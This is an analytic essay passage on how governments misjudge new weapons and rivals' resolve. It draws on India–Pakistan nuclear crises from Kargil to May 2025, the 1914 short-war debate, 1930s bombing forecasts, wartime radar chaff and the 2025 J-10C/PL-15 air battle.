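Secrecy can also mislead a weapon's owner. Before the Second World War, Britain had a secret sonar called Asdic for finding submarines. Brodie thought that the secrecy prevented general discussion of Asdic's limits, and that the navy trusted the device so much that it neglected to build enough escort ships. When few people are allowed to know about a weapon, few can challenge estimates of its performance, so secrecy may produce the kind of overprecision that Schub found when presidents left out their diplomats.

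In a crisis, a government may have only days to decide whether to reveal a weapon. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, analysed this choice for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They used a mathematical model of an aggressor and a defender, with no human players, and identified three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense:

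- A much stronger state can reveal a weapon as a substitute for military action, if its rival has underestimated the gap between them.
- A state facing a risk-taking rival of similar strength can reveal one to make the rival reconsider its gamble.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal one to compensate. The study gives Russia's losses in Ukraine as an example, and expected Moscow to display more new weapons than Washington in the coming years.

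In each case, the rival has to notice the display and raise its estimate of the other side's strength, which is hard to achieve with an untested weapon. A parade or a missile test proves that a weapon exists and perhaps that it flies, but Mehmed's guns convinced rivals because they brought down defended walls. A rival that sees only a display may reasonably conclude that the weapon is a bluff or will not work in war. In the third situation, the state's older weapons have just disappointed, which gives rivals another reason to doubt the new ones. Jensen and colleagues warn that a badly planned display could trigger escalation or give an adversary time to develop countermeasures.

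## Crisis behaviour of new nuclear powers

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The tests proved that the bombs worked, but gave neither government any evidence of how the other would behave in a crisis. New nuclear rivals have to find that out when both already have the weapons.

When two rivals first have nuclear weapons, neither knows what would make the other use them. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, date Pakistan's first description of its red lines to January 2002. General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw the arsenal, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. By then the two countries had fought a limited war and were in another crisis. Kidwai did not define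 "a large part", and time alone will not lead the two countries to agree on where these red lines lie, because Pakistan has reasons to stay vague. According to Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Pakistan believes that ambiguity strengthens deterrence against India, which has larger conventional forces.

New nuclear powers also have new command systems. Pakistan created its National Command Authority, which controls the arsenal, only in 2000. A government cannot be sure before a crisis that its generals will keep civilian leaders informed.

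Each side must also guess what the other's military movements mean. Many missiles and aircraft can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, so moving them may be a precaution, a threat or the start of an attack. India and Pakistan still had this problem in February 2019, when their aircraft fought over Kashmir. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, says Indian officials told him that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser, John Bolton, that India had moved first. By Pompeo's account, American officials took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration. He notes that both governments got Washington's attention by talking of nuclear danger, so officials may report an alert to influence a mediator, whether or not they believe it.

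India and Pakistan had some nuclear rules in place during their 2002 crisis. Under an older agreement, they exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every 1 January, and they did so that year while their armies were mobilised against each other. But they did not agree to give notice of ballistic missile tests until 2005, or reach an agreement on nuclear accidents until 2007.

### Experience and fear

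Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, tested whether such inexperience affects behaviour. He studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A dispute is *reciprocated* if the target responds in the same way. Most earlier researchers considered only whether a state had nuclear weapons, but Horowitz also counted how long it had had them. Using several statistical models and some illustrative cases, he found that acquiring the bomb makes a state significantly more likely to reciprocate when challenged, and its opponents significantly more likely to reciprocate when it challenges them, but that both effects reverse over time.

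This is roughly what the bargaining models would predict. Just after a test, the new owner may think the bomb has greatly improved its position while its rival thinks little has changed, so neither gives way. Each later dispute gives both sides some shared evidence.

The difference between new and experienced nuclear powers could also come from the countries' other circumstances. Long experience of nuclear weapons belongs mostly to a few states, chiefly the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, while the newest owners include India and Pakistan, which had already fought three wars. Comparing each state with its own past reduces this problem. The political science site Good Authority did so with data up to 2001, and found that China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain were all involved in fewer disputes per year after they got the bomb than before. Rates rose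 for South Africa and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet figure rests on only four years without nuclear weapons. These averages don't contradict Horowitz, since a few dangerous years may barely change the average over a long calm period, but they suggest that the danger, if real, is temporary.

The political scientist Michael Cohen, in *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, offers a psychological explanation for the change. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Leaders who have never been close to nuclear war can easily recall threats that worked but none that nearly ended in disaster, so they approve assertive policies. They become more restrained if an opponent's response makes them fear that nuclear war is imminent. According to a review of the book by NIICE, a Nepalese institute, proliferation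 is dangerous when leaders learn that "nuclear assertion is safe" and safe when they learn the opposite.

Cohen's two main cases are the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Nikita Khrushchev pressed the West over Berlin and then put missiles in Cuba, but became more cautious after the October 1962 crisis. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief and later its president, launched the Kargil operation in 1999 and grew more cautious after the standoff with India in 2001–02. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* extends the argument to Iran, predicting that if the country built a bomb, its leaders would quickly learn that nuclear threats do more harm than good.

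Horowitz measures a state's nuclear experience by the age of its arsenal, but the fear that Cohen describes is felt by individual leaders, so a state may lose it when a leader leaves office. Musharraf resigned in August 2008. Three months later, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 174 people in Mumbai. Sood thinks there was credible evidence that Pakistan's intelligence service was involved. The timing fits Cohen's theory, but one case is weak support, and the Pakistani state's role is disputed.

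It is also hard to show that fear caused the restraint. Something milder nearly always follows a leader's worst crisis, whether or not he learned anything from it. Other psychologists' findings point towards a longer period of danger. Caleb Pomeroy, in a memo for the *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, argues that nuclear weapons give leaders a sense of power that can return whenever the weapons come up. In a computer analysis of US foreign policy documents from the Cold War, he found that officials used more language of power, but not more language of security, when discussing nuclear weapons than conventional ones. He concedes that officials may discuss the two kinds of weapon in different circumstances, which could explain the difference.

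### When both sides have the bomb

Horowitz's result covers disputes with any opponent. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, looked at pairs of nuclear states. They found that these pairs were not significantly less likely than others to fight wars, and were neither more nor less prone to minor conflict. Earlier work had implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

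An estimate that large is typical of a problem that statisticians call *separation*. If ordinary pairs of states go to war once in every 1,000 years of observation, then 500 such years for nuclear pairs would produce half a war on average at the same rate, with a 61 per cent chance of none. Observing no wars in those 500 years would therefore be only weak evidence that the bomb prevents war. The usual statistical model, logistic regression, estimates how much nuclear weapons reduce the odds of war by finding the coefficient that best fits the data. When a group has no wars, the fit keeps improving as the estimated odds approach zero, so the software stops at an arbitrary point. Because the coefficient is a logarithm, a value of −14.8 means that the estimated odds of war are 2.7 million times lower.

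Counting a single war in the 500 years raises the estimated rate for nuclear pairs to one in 500, twice the ordinary rate. Political scientists usually define a war as a conflict that kills more than 1,000 combatants, and many lists count the Kargil conflict in Kashmir as one. Whether nuclear weapons seem to prevent war can therefore depend on whether a data set includes Kargil.

Bell and Miller also found that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons have more minor conflict than other pairs but no more wars, apparently because a state's interests expand once it acquires them. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence.

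All these studies may miss indirect conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of it to the existing data and found that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast about the research, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, gives proxy warfare, covert action and cyber operations as examples. If rivals move from border clashes to proxies as they gain experience, the number of direct disputes will fall even if their hostility does not. Such a shift could explain part of the calming effect that Horowitz found, though neither study tests this.

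### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and seemed close to a lasting improvement in relations. Pakistani soldiers were already preparing to cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. That spring they occupied mountain positions at 14,000 to 16,000 feet, overlooking the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri militants.

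The Indian and Pakistani armies made different guesses about what their new nuclear weapons allowed. On Sood's reading, Pakistan's generals thought the weapons would let them take territory without facing a full-scale Indian response. No earlier case supported this belief. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control and kept that order in place even after losing two aircraft and a helicopter.

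Nuclear signals added to the confusion. On 30 May, Pakistan's foreign secretary said that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later, a spokesman said the foreign secretary had not meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then a White House official, later wrote that US intelligence had seen signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations. Musharraf and India both denied moving nuclear weapons. The reports mainly alarmed Washington. If Pakistan intended a signal to India, it failed, because India did not respond.

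It later emerged that Pakistan's generals had not fully briefed their own government either. Indian intelligence intercepted calls between Musharraf and his chief of staff that showed the army was running the operation, and India sent the transcripts to Sharif through a private channel. India was thus negotiating with a prime minister who may have known less about the operation than it did. Sharif flew to Washington in early July to ask for help, but President Bill Clinton told him to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July.

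Scholars disagree about what Kargil shows. Sumit Ganguly sees India's refusal to cross the Line of Control, in 1999 and again in 2001–02, as evidence that nuclear deterrence in South Asia is robust. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang think the bomb encouraged Pakistan to pursue its old aims more vigorously for a while but did not help it achieve them. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects even the claim of temporary encouragement. The same weapons could have made Pakistan bolder and India more careful. But Pakistan's motives remain uncertain, because nobody can observe what its army would have done in 1999 without the bomb.

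India and Pakistan also had some experience, since both had some nuclear capability well before the tests. Hagerty, in *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation*, finds that they nearly went to war over Indian military exercises in 1987, partly because Pakistan's capability was still so new. In a 1990 crisis over Kashmir, when both were aware of the nuclear danger, they acted more cautiously. If they had learned caution by 1990, Kargil shows that they could forget it, or that Musharraf had never learned it.

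### The same pair in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, 27 years after both countries tested nuclear weapons, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. The four days of fighting that followed killed fewer than 200 people.

Some of the two sides' conduct suggests that they had learned from earlier crises. India avoided military targets on the first night, then told Pakistan's head of military operations that its strikes were over unless Pakistan escalated. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, found no evidence that piloted aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace. Neither army tried to seize territory. The two military operations chiefs arranged the ceasefire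 by telephone, whereas their hotline had gone unused throughout the 2001–02 crisis.

There was also much less talk of nuclear weapons. Yusuf and Zeb argue that provocative nuclear statements have become rarer with each crisis since 1998, which they think may reflect growing confidence on both sides that deterrence will hold. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, agrees that leaders have been more restrained than outsiders assume. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so people from both countries hold this view, though both men have an interest in portraying their own side as responsible.

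The use of force increased even as the nuclear rhetoric declined. India claimed a ground raid across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a site beyond Kashmir in 2019, and hit air bases across much of Pakistan in 2025. The two countries used cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and armed drones against each other for the first time. India also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which guarantees Pakistan most of its river water. In 2002, Pakistani officials had warned that scrapping the treaty would amount to economic strangulation, which was on Kidwai's list. Pakistan now said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

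Each side had learned from experience that it could survive the previous level of violence, and both then went beyond it. This is consistent with Cohen's theory, since leaders can learn from a crisis that ends well that assertion is safe. After the ceasefire, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India and described the strikes as a "new normal". He was extrapolating from limited clashes to larger ones that India and Pakistan have never fought.

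The two sides still had trouble interpreting each other's actions. Pakistan publicly denied launching drones at India on the night of 7 May, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation the next morning as a new attack. By the final night, according to the Stimson Center, neither government could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. India's targets that night included Nur Khan air base, just over a kilometre from the offices that manage Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. It is unclear whether Pakistan saw this attack as a threat to its nuclear command. India denied rumours that it had also struck a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and there is almost no evidence for them.

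Outsiders had similar difficulties. On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, US officials received "alarming intelligence" that led Vice President JD Vance to call Modi, although he had said the day before that the war was none of America's business. The officials have not said what the intelligence was. Clary thinks preparations to fire conventional missiles probably would not have changed American policy, and raises the possibility that the intelligence concerned a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. Yusuf and Zeb say there is no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing its nuclear weapons for use during any of the five crises they studied, from 2001 to 2025. They add that both countries keep their arsenals several steps away from use.

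On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later, the defence minister said none was scheduled. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) interprets the announcement as a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability, while Yusuf and Zeb say that the prime minister called a meeting and then cancelled it. Observers therefore disagreed about whether the clearest apparent nuclear signal of the crisis was intended as one, even though Pakistan had first tested nuclear weapons 27 years earlier.

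### A small and selected record

Most of the 36 possible pairs among the nine nuclear states have never come close to fighting. Clary counts three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999, and the fighting between the same two countries in May 2025. The first came five years after China's first nuclear test and the second came one year after India and Pakistan's 1998 tests, which fits the idea that new owners are more dangerous. The third came 27 years after the 1998 tests, which doesn't fit that idea, but three cases from two pairs are weak evidence either way.

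Statistical studies of nuclear crises face the same shortage of cases. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-examined a well-known finding that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win. When they calculated the uncertainty correctly from the same data, the result was no longer statistically significant. They consider it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to draw conclusions from events this rare.

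The cases are also far from a random sample. States build nuclear weapons largely because they have dangerous enemies, so new owners would probably have more disputes than other states even if the weapons had no effect. Another selection effect works in the opposite direction. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that states become more likely to be attacked as they get closer to acquiring the bomb. If an attack stops a programme, the pair of states most willing to fight is missing from the data on nuclear pairs. Leaders also tend to avoid crises that seem likely to end in nuclear war, so the crises on record may be safer than the ones they avoided.

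India and Pakistan have had six militarised crises since their 1998 tests, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in any of them. By the rule for flawless tests, this record is compatible with a risk of up to 39 per cent per crisis. If the true risk were 1 per cent per crisis, the pair would get through six crises without nuclear use 94 per cent of the time, and if it were 10 per cent, they would do so 53 per cent of the time. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 1998 would now give the lower one only a 64 per cent chance of being right. Yet over the next six crises, the lower rate implies a 6 per cent chance of nuclear use and the higher one a 47 per cent chance.

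Even this calculation assumes that future crises will resemble past ones. American diplomacy helped end nearly all of those, and *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* treats this mediation as central to how regional nuclear rivals behave. Mediation also creates risks, because a rival may believe a threat that was meant to draw in Washington. In the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, the United States at first stayed out and stepped in only after it received new intelligence. The two countries have almost no record of ending a serious crisis without American mediation.

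## The 1914 short-war expectation and later surprises from new weapons

Nuclear rivals have hardly any past wars to learn from. The general staffs of 1914 had at least six recent wars to study and had sent observers to some of them. They still disagreed about how long a European war would last, and many of their officers underestimated how hard attacking would be.

### Six wars, two readings

Most of these wars gave some reason to expect a quick decision and some reason to expect a long struggle.

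| War | Grounds for expecting a quick decision | Grounds for expecting a long war |
|---|---|---|
| American Civil War, 1861–65 | Few, but many European officers thought the armies too amateurish to learn from | It lasted four years, with nine months of siege and trench fighting at Petersburg |
| Austro-Prussian War, 1866 | Prussia won in about seven weeks | Few |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | Within seven weeks, Prussia and its allies had captured one French army and trapped the other | France raised new armies and fought on for almost five months |
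| Boer War, 1899–1902 | British columns took both Boer capitals within eight months | Entrenched riflemen stopped frontal attacks, and guerrillas fought on for two years |
| Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Japan kept attacking and won | Both armies suffered enormous losses in Manchuria |
| Balkan Wars, 1912–13 | The Balkan allies drove the Ottomans out of most of their European territory in weeks | A Bulgarian assault on the fortified lines outside Constantinople failed |

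A planner's forecast therefore depended on which past war he treated as most similar to the next one. France and Germany had fought each other in 1870, and now had better railways. Officers who expected a repeat of that war could set aside Manchuria and the Balkans on the grounds that those places had little modern transport. This is the regrouping of cases that Knight described, and nothing in the record showed which grouping was right.

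The last war between great powers before 1914 was fought in Manchuria. At Mukden in 1905 both sides lost almost a third of their forces, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Russo-Japanese War*, and by the end of the war Japan was low on ammunition and its economy was strained. European observers could see that firepower had become deadlier. But Kuehn (2014), in *The Great War*, explains that they also concluded that the more determined side wins, as Japan seemed to have done. He calls this lesson misleading but not unreasonable, especially since the Japanese played down how close the land war had come to stalemate. Observers could not tell from one war whether Japan won because its infantry kept attacking or because Russia was facing a revolution at home.

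1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), by the historian Oliver Stein, says that Japan's victory in the Russo-Japanese War seemed to confirm the German army's belief in the offensive. It also led Germany to buy much more heavy artillery for its field army, so that it could break strong defensive positions.

Some officers argued that better guns helped the attacker. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and the difference grows to 10,000 if everyone fires ten times a minute. The arithmetic is correct, but the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders. Foch also left out that the defenders can lie in a trench while the attackers have to cross open ground, so faster fire mostly means more hits on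 the attackers.

### Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, spent eight years studying future war and published six volumes on it. In a conversation printed with the 1899 English abridgement, *Is War Now Impossible?*, he said that a soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and that smokeless powder hid him as he fired. Bloch quoted a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while the attackers crossed 300 yards. The 64 survivors would then face a trench that might still hold most of its defenders, so four attackers to one defender was not enough. Another estimate he cited was that a successful assault needed about eight to one.

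He concluded that everyone would dig in and that a spade would be as indispensable as a rifle. Battles would last for days without a clear winner. After terrible early losses, the armies would face each other in a kind of stalemate while their countries ran out of food and money.

By Bloch's account, a council of experts examined his book for the Russian emperor, found some mistakes, and recommended it for all staff officers. The strongest disagreement was over the bayonet, which Bloch thought obsolete and General Dragomirov, a Russian veteran, thought decisive.

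Bloch was much better at predicting what the weapons would do than how people would respond to them. He expected generals to give up frontal attacks for good after one or two massacres, but they went on ordering them for years. He also thought a great war had become impossible because it would be suicidal for any government that tried it. Four empires did collapse during or soon after the war, but their rulers had gone to war anyway. His interviewer, the journalist W. T. Stead, suspected rapid fire would use up the ammunition. Bloch replied that there was always plenty, but by 1915 the armies were desperately short of shells.

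Even his forecast of stalemate fitted some fronts better than others. Kuehn points out that the Eastern Front saw much movement and that Germany won many large offensives there.

### Did anyone believe in a short war?

For decades, historians thought that most leaders in 1914 expected a short war. The American historian Lancelot Farrar, who worked mainly on Germany, popularised the term "short-war illusion" for this expectation. He used it to argue that foreign and military considerations, more than domestic politics, explained the decisions to go to war.

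Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued more broadly that Europeans came to believe in attack while technology was favouring defence. He quotes officers and politicians from several countries. A British general thought the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Émile Driant, a French deputy, said the first great battle would decide the war and that wars would be short. Van Evera considers this belief a principal cause of the war, for two main reasons. If states believe conquest is easy, they see more to gain from expansion and more to fear from their neighbours. They also place more value on a small head start, so they hurry to mobilise before their rivals. In July 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed mobilising.

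In the 1990s the German historian Stig Förster challenged the view that the German General Staff had expected a short war, notably in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995). He argued that Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the chief of the General Staff, and his colleagues knew that a war would be long and might well be unwinnable. Stein's account supports much of this. Moltke eventually became convinced that the war would be long however his opening offensive went, and two leading military writers, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, agreed. But many in the General Staff and the Prussian War Ministry believed that a war between armies of millions had to be short.

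Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, extends the argument to the other powers and concludes that no country's leaders agreed that the war would be short. Britain began raising armies that would not be ready to fight until well into 1915, with little cabinet debate. Joffre's offensives were meant to pin down German troops while Russia attacked, not to win the war at a stroke. Some French and Russian planners did hope that British sea power would end the war within four months.

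Morgan-Owen also distinguishes the belief that attacking is the best way to fight from the belief that it will bring victory quickly. Foch praised the offensive as warmly as anyone, but he also wrote that modern wars absorb all of a nation's resources. Many of Van Evera's quotations therefore show that officers believed in attack, but only some, such as Driant's, show that they expected a short war.

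The two camps also rely on different kinds of evidence. Speeches and field manuals were partly meant to inspire troops, so private doubts are probably a better guide to what generals believed. But private statements may also have been meant to persuade. Moltke cited his fear of a long war when he argued for a much larger army in 1912, so he had a reason to sound pessimistic.

The historian Allan Mitchell identifies a more basic difficulty with Förster's argument in a 1998 review of *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg* (1996), a collection that includes an essay by Förster. He objects that Förster cannot explain why Moltke kept the plan for a quick victory, or why he pressed for an early attack whenever politics seemed to allow one.

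### Planning for a war they doubted

One answer is that German planners aimed for a quick victory because it was the only kind they could see a way to achieve, however likely they thought it was. The plan of 1905, named after Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, was to destroy the French army within about forty days and then turn on Russia. The planners thought that their enemies, who had more people and money, would win a long war.

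Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, writes that a short-war illusion prevailed among planners, yet most of them feared a prolonged war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called the decision a "leap into the dark". Herwig stresses German leaders' fear that time was on Russia's side and that only war would keep Germany a great power. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, puts more weight on ambition, arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

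If leaders doubted that they could win quickly, mutual optimism explains less of the war. Expecting a longer and costlier war should have widened the range of settlements both sides preferred to fighting. Fearon's article on the causes of war offers another explanation, the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may attack while it still has a chance of winning. Russia's rearmament programme was due to be complete by about 1917, and German staff officers calculated that Germany would have no real prospect of victory after that.

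A hypothetical example shows how a pessimistic government can still choose war. Suppose it values a quick victory at 100, a long war at 0 and lasting peace at 60. It sees a 30 per cent chance of a quick victory if it fights now, and a 10 per cent chance if it has to fight in three years. Fighting now is worth 30. If war is certain to come anyway, waiting is worth only 10, so the government attacks, even though it thinks failure is more than twice as likely as success. If there is a chance *q* that war will never come, waiting is worth 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so waiting is better when *q* is above 40 per cent.

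In this example, the choice depends on whether war is coming anyway, and Germany could not learn that from any past war. Moltke thought it was, and in December 1912 he said of war, "the sooner, the better". Two German businessmen drew the opposite conclusion. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes said that three or four more quiet years would make Germany the economic master of Europe. A week before the assassination at Sarajevo, the banker Max Warburg told the Kaiser that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. The soldiers were extrapolating from Russian railways and army sizes, and the businessmen from German industry.

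Doubts that the war would be short influenced German preparations somewhat, but not enough to make Germany ready for a long one. Moltke wanted to build up supplies, but the War Ministry blocked him, reasoning that modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the opening battles would give up. Bloch also believed economies were fragile, but he concluded from this that nobody could wage a great war at all. The ministry and Bloch both underestimated how long governments could keep their economies and armies going.

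Moltke also dropped Schlieffen's plan to march through the Netherlands, because a neutral Dutch coast would let Germany import goods during a blockade. This sensible precaution against a long war made the crisis of 1914 more dangerous, because the German army had less room to advance and had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start, which left less time for diplomacy. In Debs's model of that July, a government can stay confident even when it sees its enemy eager to fight. Moltke's changes suggest that a government with serious doubts can also make war more likely through its preparations.

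German naval planners made a different mistake, which was to expect Britain to blockade the German coast at close range. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had built a battle fleet to attack the blockading ships there. In 1912 the British began planning to block the distant exits from the North Sea instead. Stein reports that the German naval staff gamed an attack on the British fleet in British home waters in 1913, and the German fleet was annihilated in the game. Tirpitz's navy still had no alternative plan when war came. The expectation of a close blockade had been plausible until Britain changed its plans, and the new German fleet gave Britain a good reason to change them.

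### Bombing forecasts in the 1930s

Twenty years later, British officials made the opposite mistake about air attack. They greatly overestimated how many people bombing would kill.

Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War, killing some 1,400 people and injuring about 3,400, or roughly 16 casualties per ton. The raids on London caused far more casualties per ton, especially two daylight attacks in the summer of 1917 that caught people unprepared and together killed or injured more than 800. The Air Staff gave these raids more weight and in the 1920s settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths. Richard Titmuss described how these estimates developed in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history of the home front.

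By 1937 official planners expected an attack lasting 60 days, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. At 50 casualties per ton, those totals correspond to 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped close to that weight on Britain during the Blitz, about 40,000 tons from September 1940 to May 1941. But the bombs killed about 43,000 people, or roughly one per ton, while the planners had expected 17 per ton. All German air attacks on Britain in the Second World War, including flying bombs and rockets, killed about 60,000 civilians.

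| | Forecast of 1937 | The Blitz, 1940–41 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 60 days | About 8 months |
| Bombs dropped | 36,000 tons (implied) | About 40,000 tons |
| Deaths | 600,000 | About 43,000 |
| Deaths per ton | 17 | About 1 |

The planners had taken a rate from a handful of raids and multiplied it by more than a hundred times the weight of bombs dropped in the whole of the earlier war. Later raids killed fewer people per ton because many bombs fell on damaged or empty buildings, night bombing was inaccurate, and people had shelters and warning sirens. The forecast also encouraged precautions that made it less accurate, such as the government's evacuation of about 1.5 million people from the cities in September 1939. But evacuation can hardly explain most of a fourteenfold error, since many of those people had gone home before the Blitz began.

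Officials also expected mass panic. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that there might be three or four million psychiatric cases in the first six months. Nothing like this happened. The planners had few data on physical injuries and even fewer on how city-dwellers would behave under bombing night after night.

The forecast's most serious flaw was its assumption that Germany could and would open the war with an all-out attack on London. In September 1938 a study by the German air force concluded that it lacked the means for a decisive air campaign against Britain. It could bomb London heavily only after Germany captured airfields in France and the Low Countries in 1940, which few British planners had foreseen.

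Overestimating a weapon can encourage restraint. The former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown over London and imagined German bombers following the same route. Chamberlain also had other reasons to avoid war, so historians disagree about how much this fear affected the Munich agreement, in which Britain let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. In the bargaining models, a government that expects war to do it more damage will accept a worse settlement. The exaggerated forecast may therefore have helped to postpone the war by making Britain more willing to give up Czechoslovak territory.

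### The foil that both sides withheld

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each invented the same weapon against radar and then left it unused. The weapon, which the British called *Window* and the Germans *Düppel*, was strips of metal foil or metal-coated paper that an aircraft dropped in bundles. A strip reflects radar best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength. The Würzburg, an important German radar, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres filled its screens with false echoes.

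Trials in 1942 showed both air forces that the strips worked, but each worried that the other side would pick them up off the ground and copy them within weeks. Neither country had a good defence against them. Britain cancelled plans to use Window that spring. In Germany, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was so alarmed by the results that he restricted further work, which also held up the search for a defence.

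Each government had thought carefully about the worst that could follow from using the strips, and held them back to protect the secret, not knowing that the other already had it. Meanwhile, Britain continued to lose bombers to radar-guided guns and fighters.

By the summer of 1943, Germany had few bombers left to send against Britain, so the British had less to fear if Germany copied Window. They first used it on the night of 24 July, in a raid on Hamburg. Of the 791 bombers, 12 (1.5 per cent) failed to return. At the loss rate of earlier raids on the city, about 6 per cent, nearly 50 would have been lost. Germany began using its own strips over Britain that autumn, to little effect.

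The British had correctly expected the Germans to adapt to Window, but German copying of it caused less trouble than new tactics and radars. German controllers stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber and instead sent groups of fighters towards the bomber stream or told them to hunt by eye over the burning target. New airborne radars used a wavelength that the existing strips did not jam. In a raid on Nuremberg in March 1944, Bomber Command still dropped Window but lost 95 of 795 aircraft (12 per cent), whereas the loss rate at Hamburg would have meant losing about 12 aircraft.

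### Chinese fighters and missiles in May 2025

Strategists remember 1914, the Blitz and Hamburg largely because the results surprised people. First uses of new weapons that went roughly as expected attract less attention. The United States never tested the uranium bomb design it dropped on Hiroshima, because its physicists were sure it would work, and it did. A list of famous surprises therefore cannot show how often forecasts about new weapons fail. The errors also include both underestimates and overestimates. Many officers in 1914 underrated defensive firepower, while British officials in the 1930s overrated bombing.

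The air battle between India and Pakistan on the night of 6–7 May 2025 is another example. Pakistan flew the Chinese-built J-10C fighter, armed with the PL-15, a long-range Chinese air-to-air missile. Neither had been used in combat before. US officials told Reuters the next day that Pakistani J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-made Rafale. Pakistan claimed five, and later six. At the end of May, India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, admitted some losses but rejected the figure of six.

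In August 2025 Reuters reported that the Indian side had misjudged the missile's range. Indian pilots believed it was about 150 kilometres, close to the range advertised for the export version, and thought they were safely beyond it. Pakistani officials said the missile that hit the Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away. The Indian pilots seem to have treated the advertised range as a limit, but an advertised figure is weak evidence about a rival's weapon, since the seller may exaggerate it to attract buyers or understate it to mislead enemies.

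Observers revised their opinions quickly. Shares in the J-10's manufacturer rose sharply within days, and in October Indonesia's defence minister said that his country would buy the aircraft. But the battle is a small sample, and nobody outside the two governments knows how many missiles Pakistan fired. Indians found a largely intact PL-15 in a field in Punjab, so at least one probably missed. Suppose an observer starts with the Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all hit rates as equally likely, and then learns of two hits. She should expect a hit rate of 50 per cent if Pakistan fired four missiles, but 14 per cent if it fired 20.

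The result also depended on how the two sides fought. An Indian naval officer said in a talk in Indonesia that India's losses came from political orders not to attack Pakistani bases or air defences that night. Pakistani officials credited a network that sent the fighters radar data from other aircraft and ground stations. The battle may therefore have tested a whole method of fighting, against an opponent under political restrictions. Chauhan said that India found its tactical mistakes, corrected them and sent its jets back within two days.

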